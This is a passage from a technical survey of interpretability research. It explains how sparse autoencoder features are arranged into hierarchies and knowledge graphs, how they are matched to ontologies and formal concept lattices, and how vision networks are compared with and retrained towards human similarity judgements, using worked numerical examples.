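| Random dictionary with weights | 0.349 |

The last two rows show that the gain requires both the learned features and the weights. A model trained specifically for retrieval still did better on eight of the comparisons, mainly in formal mathematics.

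For a concept known in advance, the evidence favours starting with a probe or a prompt. Autoencoders make sense for discovery and when many comparisons need a common vocabulary. Small differences in scores between autoencoders may be unreliable. Chanin found that two SAEBench measures could give an autoencoder worse scores the longer it had trained. The version with 113 datasets was the most reliable, but even it did not reliably distinguish variants of one design.

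### Matching the check to the claim

For the crosswalk example, each of the four claims about a network's knowledge needs a different check.

| Claim | Check that would support it |
|---|---|
| Information about crosswalks can be decoded | On held-out pictures, a probe beats a shuffled-label control, the same probe on an untrained network and a baseline that uses only the confound |
| The network uses this information | Removing it until no new probe can read it damages the output much more than removing the same number of random directions |
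| The pattern matches the human concept | Recall and precision are high on new pictures, including streets without crosswalks and crosswalks in unusual styles |
| The pattern supports reasoning | The network answers correctly in new situations where surface similarity suggests the wrong answer, and changing the pattern changes only the conclusions that depend on it |

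## Arranging extracted concepts into hierarchies and knowledge graphs

A sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features yields a list of up to 6,144 concept names in no useful order. "Tennis" and "tennis racket" may be thousands of places apart, with nothing to connect them. Suppressing everything about tennis in a model's output, or passing the concepts to a reasoning program, requires the connections as well as the names.

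The most basic relation links a general concept to a more specific one. Grandien and colleagues interpret this relation more loosely than an ontology's "is a". Their hierarchies can include both "tennis is a sport" and "a tennis racket is a specific aspect of tennis".

### From co-activation to a graph

The usual evidence for such a link is co-activation. If nearly every image that activates "tennis racket" also activates "tennis", but many images activate "tennis" alone, then "tennis" is probably the more general concept. Grandien and colleagues ran 500,000 captioned web images through each autoencoder and applied a measure from Wittenmayer and colleagues. For a possible parent p and child c,

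C(p, c) = (sum of c's activations on images where p is also active) / (sum of c's activations on all images).

The threshold for an edge is 0.9. Suppose the child feature, "tennis racket", is active on 100 images, and the parent, "tennis", is active on 82 of those. If the racket feature averages 4 on the 82 images and 1 on the other 18, C is 328/346, or 0.95, and the pair gets an edge. If it averages 2 on the 82 and 5 on the 18, C is 164/254, or 0.65, and the pair gets no edge. The parent can therefore be inactive on images where the child is weakly active, but not on those where the child is strongly active.

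Grandien and colleagues clean the raw graph in several ways. They leave out features active on fewer than 20 of the 500,000 images, because proportions based on so few cases are unreliable. They remove any feature whose children make up 5% or more of the dictionary, about 300 features, since such a feature is often active almost everywhere and has no clear meaning. They also drop isolated groups whose top feature has fewer than five descendants. Finally, they delete redundant edges, such as sport → tennis racket when the graph already contains sport → tennis and tennis → tennis racket. A feature can keep several parents, so the result is not always a tree.

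The graph's links depend on which features the network activates together, which images were chosen, and how much overlap the builder requires for a link. Raising that threshold shrinks the graph, but it barely changed how the autoencoders compared with one another.

### Six requirements for a hierarchy

An edge shows only that two features overlap. To test whether the whole graph deserves to be called a hierarchy, Grandien and colleagues first measure how coherent each feature is:

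s(f) = Σ aᵢaⱼ · sim(eᵢ, eⱼ) / Σ aᵢaⱼ

Here aᵢ is the feature's activation on image i (rescaled to between 0 and 1), eᵢ is an encoder's vector for that image, and sim is cosine similarity. A feature that responds only to tennis rackets scores high because the images that activate it resemble one another, while a feature for sport in general scores lower. The researchers then score six requirements.

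| Requirement | Score |
|---|---|
| Abstractness: a child is more specific than its parent | Share of edges with s(parent) < s(child) |
| Sibling similarity: children of one parent resemble one another | Average cosine similarity between the children's typical images, over all pairs |
| Activation implication: an active child comes with an active parent | P(parent active, given child active) |
| Activation dominance: the parent is at least as strong as the child | P(parent ≥ child, given both active) |
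| Refinement frequency: an active parent often has an active child | P(at least one child active, given parent active) |
| Conditional correlation: parent and child rise together | Rank correlation between the parent and its strongest child, on images with an active child |

In the tennis example, implication is 82/100, or 0.82. Dominance counts only the 82 images that activate both features, so if "tennis" is at least as strong as "tennis racket" on 50 of them, dominance is 50/82, or 0.61. If "tennis" is active on 400 images and at least one of its children is active on 240 of those, refinement frequency is 0.60. Refinement frequency need not reach 1, because some tennis pictures contain nothing that the dictionary represents with a more specific feature.

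Two of the scores need a point of reference. In the human-built hierarchy for the ImageNet photograph collection, 94% of links pass the abstractness test, so the test agrees well with human classification. Sibling similarity depends on the encoder. Two arbitrary features have a similarity of about 0.6 with CLIP, but only about 0.03 with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. A score of 0.65 would therefore be unremarkable for CLIP but very high for DINOv2.

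### Hard and soft absorption

The "tennis" feature is off on 18 of the 100 racket images. Some of these images may show squash, and "tennis" should be off for those. Any that show tennis are cases of hard absorption, in which the specific feature responds in place of the general one. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for female names that stops responding to "Lily" once another feature specialises in "Lily".

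Absorption follows from the training objective. Let t be the direction for tennis and r a perpendicular direction for whatever distinguishes a racket, both of length 1. A picture of a tennis racket gives the activation t + r. With separate features for t and r, the autoencoder needs strengths of 1 and 1, a total of 2. With a single feature along t + r, it needs a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, but the second has a smaller sparsity penalty. In a TopK autoencoder, the single feature uses one of the k places instead of two. So training favours a "tennis" feature that activates for tennis except where a racket is visible.

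Soft absorption varies in degree. Suppose three images contain tennis at strength 5, and each unit of the racket feature also supplies 0.5 units of tennis. If the racket feature reads 1, 2 and 3, the tennis feature supplies the remaining 4.5, 4 and 3.5. Implication and dominance are both perfect, but the rank correlation is −1 because the parent weakens as the child strengthens. In the original example, soft absorption may also explain the 32 images where "tennis" is active but weaker than "tennis racket", or they may be close-ups in which the racket is clearer than the game. Dominance should therefore be high on average but not on every image.

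Letting more features be active reduces hard absorption but can make the parent feature less specific. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tracked parent and child concepts across autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B. As the number of active features per token grew, implication rose from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. By the last stage the parent feature had become polysemantic, so it was active on the child's tokens partly because it was active on many other tokens too. Very high implication can therefore be a sign that the parent feature no longer represents a single concept.

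### What six kinds of autoencoder learn

Grandien and colleagues compared an ordinary TopK autoencoder with five designs meant to produce more structure. Two are Matryoshka autoencoders, named after nesting dolls. The first nests dictionaries. Its loss is

L = Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²,

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m features only, with m rising from 96 to 6,144. With 96 features there is no room for "tennis racket", so a general feature has to cover rackets itself and can't leave a gap for a specialist. The second variant nests sparsity levels. It has to reconstruct the input from the 64 strongest features, again from the 128 strongest, and so on up to all 6,144.

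A fourth design, EWG-SAE, divides the dictionary into groups with different sparsity penalties, and a fifth uses matching pursuit, the step-by-step encoder described earlier. The last, H-SAE, imposes a hierarchy of 361 top-level features with 16 children each, where a child can be active only if its parent is.

The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP's image vectors, with depth 1 as the top level.

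| Autoencoder | Features in the graph | Greatest depth | Features at depth 3 or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 2,120 | 3.7 | 80 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 1,012 | 3.0 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested sparsity | 3,341 | 5.7 | 1,147 |
| EWG-SAE | 974 | 2.7 | 3 |
| Matching pursuit | 0 | – | – |
| H-SAE | 6,137 | 2.0 | 0 |

Most of these hierarchies effectively have two levels. Even the plain TopK autoencoder arranged about a third of its features sensibly by abstractness and sibling similarity, but its parents and children were rarely active together and their activation strengths hardly matched. The matching pursuit version produced no graph, probably because each step subtracts what the previous feature explained, leaving little for a related feature to respond to. Results with DINOv2 and the image representations of Gemma 4 were similar, so the training method seems to matter more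 than the encoder.

The depth of 5.7 overstates how far the hierarchy progresses from general to specific concepts. Features at the second level were clearly more specific than their parents at the first, but features at lower levels were hardly more specific than their parents. About 1,700 of this autoencoder's features also overlapped heavily with a sibling, meaning that more than half of the images that activated either feature activated both. Some of the lower levels may therefore contain near-copies instead of finer distinctions.

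H-SAE shows why no single score is enough. Its design guarantees that an active child has an active parent, so its implication score is not evidence that it learned a hierarchy. Its abstractness score was close to zero, meaning its children were almost never more specific than their parents. Many children had no clear meaning. For example, one parent represented living rooms and kitchens, but the images that most strongly activated one of its children had no visible common theme.

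Soft absorption persisted in every autoencoder that produced a graph. The average correlation between parents and children was positive for each one, but each had many groups in which it was negative. Grandien and colleagues suggest that a less sparse autoencoder with consistent activations might be more useful than a sparser one without structure.

The individual hierarchies also show how language shaped CLIP's concepts. In the nested-sparsity autoencoder, "pool" has swimming pools, fishing ponds and billiards among its descendants. These look different, but CLIP groups them because it learned from captions, and the English word "pool" covers both swimming and billiards. Another group puts roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken", although an egg is not a kind of chicken. Somebody has to separate "is a" links from "is associated with" links before a reasoning program can use them.

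### Pairs that co-activate without belonging together

Implication has to be compared with how often the supposed parent is active across all images. An implication of 0.82 is strong evidence if the parent, "tennis", is active on 1% of all images, but no evidence if it is active on 82% of them.

Cao and colleagues found spurious pairs of this kind in the language model GPT-2 Small. One feature was active on 20% of tokens and had no meaning they could identify, yet it passed the co-activation test as the parent of many others. A rarer feature, for times such as "today" and "morning", appeared to have a child that responded to "Republican" and "Democrat", although the parent was only weakly active on those words.

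They therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe to detect the tokens that activate the child, and use its weights as the true direction d* of the child's concept. The score is

S = min(d* · d_child, d* · d_parent),

where d_child and d_parent are the two features' decoder directions. If the dot products are 0.8 for the child and 0.4 for the parent, S is 0.4. For the political words, the parent's value would be near zero, and so would S. Both features thus have to help reconstruct the child's concept.

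The Tree SAE builds parent-child links into the dictionary, lets a child feature be active only when its parent is, and reassigns inactive children during training. On GPT-2 Small, it produced substantially more parent-child pairs that met both conditions than TopK, Matryoshka and matching pursuit autoencoders did. It was designed to meet those conditions, so the comparison favours it, and some of its pairs still failed them. The rigid structure also left many features that never activated.

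A person can also supply the top of the hierarchy. *Digging Deeper* (Hill, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) starts with a classifier trained to recognise a few broad, labelled concepts. A two-level sparse autoencoder then searches the classifier's representation of each concept for subdivisions. On artificial kitchen scenes, it looked for ingredients such as "apple" and then for varieties such as "red apple". The resulting model recognised the ingredients with an AUC of 0.80 and the varieties with 0.79. An earlier version that finds only one extra level scored 0.80.

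So the additional level barely reduced accuracy, but these averages cover only successful discoveries. Hill and colleagues matched each discovered concept to a list of expected ones and excluded it from the evaluation if no match had an AUC above 0.7. The builder supplied the top level and fixed the number of levels, and the autoencoder found the subdivisions within them.

### A knowledge graph from a biology textbook

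A knowledge graph needs more kinds of relation than "more general than". Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026), in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features*, built one by running a biology textbook through a Gemma language model. They filtered the features before drawing edges, because many of those active on such a text track punctuation or general textbook style. They compared activations on the biology book with those on a history and a geology textbook, and shortlisted 30,000 features that were frequent in the biology book, more typical of it than of the other two, or concentrated in particular parts of it. An automated judge then used example sentences to assess whether each feature's concept was visible in them, belonged to biology and was distinctive.

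The first set of edges connects features that occur in the same sentences:

J(a, b) = (sentences with both) / (sentences with at least one)

If a occurs in 50 sentences, b in 40 and both in 30, J is 30/60, or 0.5. This measure is symmetric, so it can't show which concept is more general. The tennis features have 400 and 100 images, with 82 in common, so J would be 82/418, or 0.20, although the implication is 0.82.

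The second set of edges has a direction. It uses a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts how activations change from one layer to the next. Each of its units k has a direction r_k that it reads and a direction w_k that it writes. For feature a in the earlier layer and feature b in the later one, the weight of the edge in a given sentence is

F(a → b) = Σ (d_a · r_k)⁺ · t_k · (e_b · w_k)⁺,

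where d_a is a's decoder direction, e_b is b's encoder direction, t_k is the unit's activation, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. The sum runs over all units and over the tokens where both features are active. If the three factors for one unit on one token are 0.5, 2 and 0.4, it adds 0.4 to the edge. Winnicki and colleagues treat these edges as readable summaries of plausible pathways, and do not claim that they are the network's unique causal structure. Confirming one would take an intervention.

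To name each co-occurrence edge, the system collects sentences that activate both features and others that activate only one. It checks whether the shared sentences support both concepts, proposes a short phrase for the relation, and rejects phrases that are too general or just repeat the features' names. The sentences that activate only one feature can reveal a misleading name. One edge joined "yellow" to "national parks", and the shared sentences were mostly about Yellowstone, so the relation involved a place name, not a colour.

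Winnicki and colleagues tested the graph by comparing it with the book's table of contents. In the sentence-level graph, 87% of the edge weight joined features that belonged mainly to the same chapter. When they counted co-occurrence within whole chapters instead of sentences, the figure was 23%. They give no baseline from a random graph. With 20 chapters of equal size, random edges would stay within a chapter about 5% of the time, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the results.

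Two other explanations are harder to dismiss. The filter favoured features concentrated in particular parts of the book, which makes agreement with the chapters more likely. Much of the structure may also come from the text itself. "Lung" and "trachea" appear in the same sentences in any biology book, so a graph of ordinary words might recover the chapters just as well. That graph would be the most informative baseline. To build the optional tree that groups features for display, the system compares the features' written descriptions, without using the co-activations or the transcoder.

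### Connecting features to existing ontologies

Researchers can also use a network's features to connect structures that people have already built. Yang and colleagues do this with the rarity-weighted features described earlier. They give a language model each entry in its original context, such as the instances of a class or the axioms that mention a term. They average the features over the entry's own tokens, then compare the entry with those in the other system. The table shows results for Gemma 2 9B, scored in the same way as those for the proof assistants, where 1 is perfect.

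| Systems to match | Weighted features | Ordinary activations | Comparison of the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NELL and DBpedia (general knowledge graphs) | 0.976 | 0.931 | 0.936 |
| YAGO and Wikidata (general knowledge graphs) | 0.962 | 0.860 | 0.899 |
| Mouse and human anatomy | 0.886 | 0.812 | 0.734 |
| Two biomedical ontologies (NCIT and DOID) | 0.817 | 0.701 | 0.779 |
| Chinese and English terms for conferences | 0.754 | 0.650 | 0.230 |

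A simple correction to the ordinary activations closes part of the gap. When Yang and colleagues removed the average and the direction in which the activations varied most, the score rose to 0.864 for anatomy and to 0.760 for the Chinese terms, slightly better than the features. In all cases, features still have the advantage that a person can read the reason for a match. The Chinese word for "fee" matched "fee for conference" mainly through a feature for fees and payment structures, which accounted for 88% of the similarity. Without the weighting, the largest share came from a feature for mathematical or programming notation, and the correct entry fell to 40th place.

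Merging whole systems is harder than ranking candidates, because one false link can fuse two correct groups. Yang and colleagues took 489 mathematical problems, each stated in four proof languages, and linked two statements when each was the other's best match. The links covered 64% of statements and produced 758 groups, where there should have been 489. Links based on ordinary activations covered 34% and produced 1,096 groups. Every entry in these tests had a counterpart, but anyone merging real systems must also recognise entries that have none. The links mean only "same as", so any hierarchy in the merged system still comes from the people who built the originals.

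O'Reilly, Jiménez-Ruiz and Weyde (2025), in *Disentangling concept semantics via multilingual averaging in Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to isolate meaning through translation. They turned classes from ontologies about conferences into English texts, machine-translated them into French and Chinese, and ran all versions through Gemma 2 2B. For each class, they kept only the features that were active in both English and the other language, and averaged their strengths. They correlated the similarity between classes with a list of 174 known matches. For short texts, the correlation rose from 0.09 with English alone to 0.39 when averaged with French and 0.33 with Chinese. For longer texts, it rose from 0.18 to 0.20 with French and 0.35 with Chinese.

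English alone is a weak baseline, and there is little data. The features that survive translation also don't look like a purer form of the meaning. For one "Author" class, 3 features remained, and their automatic names referred to the token "Sant", numerical outputs and the token "N". The names may be wrong, or the features may be active on almost any text. Such features survive translation just as well as one for authorship, and Yang and colleagues found that they dominate unweighted comparisons. Adding rarity weights to the multilingual average would show how much of the gain depends on meaning.

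### Concept lattices

Formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics from the 1980s, derives a hierarchy from a table of objects and attributes without setting a threshold for each link. Let A′ be the attributes shared by all objects in a set A, and let B′ be the objects that have all attributes in a set B. A formal concept is a pair (A, B) with A′ = B and B′ = A, so neither set can grow without shrinking the other. One concept lies below another if its objects are a subset of the other's, and the concepts ordered this way form a lattice.

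Suppose photographs 1 and 2 activate "tennis" and "racket", photograph 3 activates only "tennis", and photograph 4 only "pool". The lattice places "racket" below "tennis" because every photograph that activates "racket" also activates "tennis". If absorption switches off "tennis" on photograph 2, "tennis" covers photographs 1 and 3, while "racket" covers 1 and 2. Neither set contains the other, so this one missing activation breaks the hierarchy.

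Hirth and Hanika (2022), in *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, apply this method to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They replace each neuron's value with one of two attributes, above or below a threshold. To check how much information this loses, they measure fidelity, the share of images on which a simple classifier using these attributes gives the same answer as the network. Fidelity was between 94% and 98% for networks that used the tanh activation function, which produces both positive and negative values, and were trained on images of 131 kinds of fruit and vegetables. It was 98% to nearly 100% when the simple classifier used the original neuron values.

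The method can fail completely for networks with ReLU, whose activations are never negative. For the image classifier ResNet152V2, fidelity was 99.9% with the original values and 0% with the two-way split. The lattices are also too large to read in full, with about 126,000 to 134,000 concepts for 16 neurons and 3.5 to 3.8 million for 32. Hirth and Hanika treat these sizes as upper limits on the number of concepts learned and inspect only small parts of a lattice, such as the one around plums and cherries.

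Zhang and colleagues used the same mathematics to test whether autoencoder features preserve a hierarchy that is known exactly, that of token prefixes. For example, every token that begins with "st" also begins with "s". For each prefix, they took the most selective feature that was active on at least 70% of its tokens, across 36 autoencoders for Gemma 2 2B. Only 0.8% of 58,104 nested pairs of prefixes stayed nested. In 39% of pairs, both prefixes were matched to the same feature, and in 29%, neither feature's tokens contained the other's. The features followed slightly different concepts from the ones people had defined, such as "the letter near the start" instead of "the first letter".

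In one autoencoder, the feature for "s" missed 682 tokens. On 306 of them, a feature for the fragment "st" was active, and that feature was also active on "estanding", which does not start with "s". Across the cases examined, 99.99% of the absorbing features were neither above nor below the absorbed feature in the hierarchy. Absorption here looks like one feature replacing another on tokens that fit both concepts, and a strict tree cannot represent this kind of overlap.

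Zhang and colleagues got better results when they started from the features instead of a human hierarchy. For each feature, they looked for the most selective other feature that covered at least 70% of its tokens. When that second feature was specific (active on under 1% of tokens), it represented a more general concept than the first in 70% of pairs. For example, "news media" was above "Reuters" and "CNN". But 87% of features had only a broad feature above them.

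A hierarchy that emerges without being imposed may still not reflect the concepts. Zhang and colleagues trained autoencoders on overlapping clusters of points in a plane with no parent-child relations, and a hierarchy still appeared. The features that together described an inner cluster also covered 92–95% of its outward neighbours, while the features describing those neighbours covered only 70–73% of the inner cluster. A standard feature is active on everything to one side of a straight line, so one that covers a cluster near the middle easily extends over those beyond it. Running the same procedure on artificial data with no hierarchy would show how many parent-child links this geometry produces by itself.

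## Comparing a network's concepts with human judgements, and changing the network to match

Hierarchies built from a network's features may not match the way people group things. To compare the two, researchers can show people and a network the same pictures and record which ones each treats as most alike. Where the groupings differ, researchers can retrain the network to match people or ask whether the human concepts are missing something.

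### Measuring agreement

When shown pictures of a lizard, a dog and a leaf, most people choose the leaf as the odd one out, because the other two are animals. Researchers work out a network's choice from its representations. They take the dot product of each pair of activation vectors as a similarity, find the most similar pair, and count the remaining picture as the odd one out. If the similarities are 0.6 for lizard and leaf, 0.2 for lizard and dog, and 0.1 for dog and leaf, the network's odd one out is the dog. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, found this kind of error in an image classifier. Its representations of lizards were close to those of some plants and fruits with a similar texture, colour or background.

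The similarities S can also be turned into probabilities:

p(dog is odd) = exp(S(lizard, leaf)/T) / [exp(S(lizard, leaf)/T) + exp(S(lizard, dog)/T) + exp(S(dog, leaf)/T)]

The temperature T controls how strongly the probabilities favour the top choice. With T = 1, they are 44% for the dog, 29% for the leaf and 27% for the lizard. With T = 0.1, the dog's probability rises to 98%.

Other experiments ask people to rate the similarity of each pair from 0 to 10, or to arrange pictures on a screen with similar ones close together. Researchers then rank all the pairs by similarity, once for people and once for the network, and compute Spearman's rank correlation:

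ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. If people rate lizard and dog 6, lizard and leaf 2, and dog and leaf 1, the network ranks the first two pairs in the opposite order. The rank differences are 1, 1 and 0, so ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5. This method, representational similarity analysis, uses only the order of the similarities, so the two scales don't have to match.

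How closely a network matches human judgements depends on which layer researchers examine. In *Can neural networks model the human perception of geometric shapes?*, convolutional networks matched people best in their last layer, but transformers trained on images with text did so in their middle layers. The match also depends on the context in which people judge. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (2026) cites Amos Tversky's evidence that human similarity judgements change with context and can be asymmetric, so that A seems more like B than B seems like A. A dot product can't reproduce either effect, because it is the same in both directions and in every context.

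People also disagree with one another, which limits the score any model can reach. The largest collection of odd-one-out judgements, THINGS, has 4.7 million answers about photographs of 1,854 objects. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) estimated this limit, called the noise ceiling, from 1,000 THINGS triplets that 30 people had all judged. They compared each person's answer with the most common answer among the other 29, and the two matched 67.8% of the time. Most THINGS triplets have an answer from only one person, so even a perfect model of the typical person would score only about two thirds, compared with one third for guessing.

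### How AligNet retrains a network

Muttenthaler and colleagues wanted to change how networks group objects, but THINGS has too few pictures to train them on directly. Lampinen and Greff (2025) explain in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that large vision models quickly overfit to such a small dataset and lose many of their earlier abilities. AligNet therefore uses the human judgements to adjust one network, the teacher, which then produces training data for other networks, the students.

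The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, a network trained to match images with text. Muttenthaler and colleagues left its weights unchanged and fitted a linear map to its output,

x′ = Wx + b,

so that similarities between the new vectors x′ would reproduce human choices. To see what such a map can do, suppose a representation has two coordinates, one for greenness and one for being an animal. The leaf is at (1, 0), the lizard at (0.6, 0.35) and the dog at (0.1, 0.4), which gives the similarities in the example above. If W triples the second coordinate, the similarity of lizard and dog rises from 0.2 to 1.32, while the other two stay at 0.6 and 0.1. The leaf is now the odd one out. The information about animals was there from the start, but greenness outweighed it.

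THINGS records a single choice for most triplets, so the researchers used a separate statistical model to estimate the probability of people making each choice, and fitted the map to these probabilities. They also penalised maps that did more than rescale all the coordinates equally, to preserve the fine distinctions the teacher already made. On THINGS, the map raised the teacher's accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.

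Next, the researchers ran the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet through the teacher and grouped the resulting vectors into clusters. They drew 10 million triplets, each with two pictures from one cluster and one from another. Three pictures picked at random usually have little in common, and students trained on random triplets did consistently worse at learning new categories from one example. Triplets drawn from the clusters worked as well as triplets based on ImageNet's category labels, so the method doesn't need labels.

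The teacher then gives each triplet a soft label, which is a probability for each of the three possible answers. Training adjusts all of the student's weights θ to minimise

L = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where pᵢ are the teacher's probabilities, qᵢ are the student's, and θ₀ are the student's original weights. Suppose the teacher gives 0.7 to the leaf, 0.2 to the dog and 0.1 to the lizard, while the student gives 0.29, 0.44 and 0.27, as in the example with T = 1. The first term is then about 0.35, and it falls to zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. The second term discourages large changes to the weights, so the student keeps most of its earlier abilities.

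### Results by level of abstraction

Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on Levels, a new set of judgements they collected from 473 people, with five answers per triplet. The table shows the range across seven networks. Accuracy is the share of triplets on which a network's choice matches the majority's.

| Level | Pictures in each triplet | Original networks | After AligNet | Agreement among people |
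|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | Three different categories | 35.5–57.4% | 65.7–68.6% | 61.9% |
| Fine distinctions | All from one category | 40.8–62.9% | 58.9–62.9% | 65.9% |
| Category boundaries | Two from one category, one from another | 70.4–93.7% | 93.1–94.2% | 89.2% |

The original networks were good at category boundaries, a task close to what classifiers learn in training. They were worst at broad categories, where some barely beat guessing, and AligNet helped most there. It improved fine distinctions less, and one network didn't improve on them at all.

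The aligned networks' scores on broad categories are higher than the agreement among people, but this does not mean the networks are better at the task. The human figure compares one person with the majority of the other four, while a network's score compares it with the majority of the whole group. Suppose that on every triplet four people choose the leaf and one chooses the dog. Only the four agree with the majority of the others, so human agreement is 80%, while a network that always chooses the leaf scores 100%. Taking a majority removes much of the individual variation that still affects the human figure. A fairer comparison would score both the network and each person against the same four people.

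The aligned networks also reproduced some of people's uncertainty. On broad categories, the correlation between how evenly a network spread its probabilities and how long people took to answer was between 0.48 and 0.51 after alignment, up from between −0.01 and 0.18.

Training on language did not produce the same agreement. When Muttenthaler and colleagues prompted two of Google's multimodal language models with the same triplets, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on broad categories, 61.3% on fine distinctions and 89.9% on category boundaries. The older Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0%, 58.8% and 89.2%. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that both fall well short of the aligned networks, which is true for broad categories and boundaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro beat five of the seven on fine distinctions. Current models are well ahead of both, so the comparison may no longer hold.

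### Learning from one example

If human categories reflect useful regularities, a network that groups things as people do should need fewer examples to learn a new category. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested several networks on ten datasets, giving them one labelled picture per category. AligNet improved accuracy in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and one network became 2.7 times as accurate at recognising pet breeds.

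AligNet also made networks more accurate when the test pictures differed from the training pictures. In one set of four tests, a classifier might learn "dog" from Dalmatians and then have to recognise poodles. AligNet improved every network on all four. On ImageNet-A, a collection of photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. The benefit was less consistent for blurred or noisy pictures and for drawings and sculptures, where the SigLIP students became slightly worse.

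The human judgements account for only part of these gains. As a control, the researchers trained students on a teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements. These students still showed most of the improvement in learning from one example, so it came mainly from copying a strong teacher. The teacher fitted to human judgements did better in 80 of 110 comparisons, a small but fairly consistent advantage.

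Greater similarity to people doesn't always help either. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) describes earlier work that found a U-shaped relationship, in which models that were very similar or very dissimilar to people learned better from few examples than models in between.

### Whether the structure was already there

AligNet adds human structure to a network, so an aligned network's agreement with people is not evidence that the original network had the same concepts. The control experiments provide some evidence about the original networks. The table gives accuracy on broad categories for three networks. In the third column, the student copied the teacher that had not been fitted to human judgements. In the fourth, only a linear map was fitted to the human judgements in THINGS, and the network's weights stayed fixed.

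| Network | Original | Copying the unfitted teacher | Linear map only | Full AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained to classify images | 36.1% | 56.2% | 41.0% | 67.7% |
| DINOv2, trained on images without labels | 57.4% | 49.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
| SigLIP, trained on images with text | 46.9% | 51.7% | 68.2% | 68.5% |

For SigLIP, the linear map did almost as well as full retraining, although it was fitted to one set of pictures and tested on another. This suggests that SigLIP's representation already contained the broad categories in a form that a linear map could extract, like the animal coordinate in the example. For ViT-B, the linear map added only 5 points, while full retraining added 32. Either ViT-B's representation lacked most of this structure, or it contained the structure in a form that a linear map could not use.

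A fitted map also makes it harder to tell which network resembles people most. Avitan and Golan fitted maps for 20 vision networks to the THINGS judgements. They then used one fitted network at a time to generate artificial answers, with as much variation as human ones, and fitted all 20 networks to those answers from scratch. Ideally, the network that generated the answers would always predict them best, but it did so less than 80% of the time, even with millions of triplets. Guessing would pick the right network 5% of the time. The network with the best fitted score may therefore not be the most human-like, especially when scores are close. One cause is that fitting changes the similarities that the researchers want to compare.

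Leaving human judgements out of the extraction gives a stronger test of what networks learn by themselves. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) computed the similarities between 22,248 photographs in each of 162 vision models. They broke down each model's similarities into 50 dimensions and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. People then looked at the pictures that scored highest on a sample of the dimensions, and found no common theme in 78% of the dimensions most specific to one model, compared with 4% of the most widely shared ones. About 80% of the most widely shared dimensions had a theme based at least partly on meaning, such as animals or food. Models with more of these shared dimensions also predicted human similarity judgements better.

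Some human-like structure therefore arises without training on similarity judgements, as the hierarchies extracted from autoencoders also suggest. It may still come from people indirectly, since many of these models learned from human labels or captions. Language models also show human-like structure, which may come from the human-written text they learned from. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), Du and colleagues had two early models, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, make millions of odd-one-out choices. The 66 dimensions that best explained each model's choices were mostly interpretable and close to those found for people.

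Agreement on similarity is also a limited test of abstraction. *Aligned Machine* (2026) cites research showing that people give more weight to shared relations than to surface features when they judge similarity. But the odd-one-out method reduces each pair of pictures to one number. That number can match human judgements even if the network doesn't represent any relation between the pictures' parts. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't account for context or higher-order relations, and that human judgements contain errors and may vary between cultures.

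### Aligning a concept graph during training

A human knowledge graph can supply the relations that similarity judgements leave out. In *Aligning Knowledge Graphs Provided by Humans and Generated from Neural Networks*, Li and Zhou (2024) trained a network to produce its own graph of unnamed entities and relations for each input, and matched this graph to a human one during training.

To compare the two graphs, they gave every entity and relation a long vector of values close to 1 or −1. A fact with head A, relation B and tail C becomes

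K = H∗A + R∗B + T∗C,

where H, R and T are fixed vectors that mark the three roles, and ∗ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. Multiplying K by H gives approximately A again, because H∗H is 1 in every coordinate and the other two terms act as noise. An algorithm pairs the network's facts with the most similar human facts, and training minimises the average of 1 − cos(K_network, K_human) over the pairs. Once the entities have partners, training also corrects the parts of the network's graph that contradict the human one and leaves the rest alone.

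Li and Zhou tested this on handwritten digits, using 15 human facts about which digits contain straight lines, curves or crossings. Every human concept matched one of the network's 28 unnamed entities, with an average similarity of 0.993. The network classified 97.2% of test digits correctly.

The similarity of 0.993 is weak evidence that the network's concepts mean the same as the human ones. Training adjusts the network's vectors to raise this number, and the matching has no minimum similarity, so it pairs every human concept with one of the network's even when none fits well. A useful control would be to train with false facts, such as "one contains a curve". If the similarity were just as high, the 0.993 would only show that the optimisation worked. Another check would be whether the entity matched to "curve" is active for curved digits and inactive for straight ones. Li and Zhou also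 give no accuracy for the same network without the human graph, so we can't tell whether the human knowledge helped it classify digits.

### When the human concepts are incomplete

All of these methods treat the human concepts as the standard. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, argue that a mismatch can instead show that people are missing a concept. They imagine a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by two concepts, distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to rise whenever the other falls. But on a round Earth, diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both poles. The traveller can reconcile the two concepts only by adding a third, depth.

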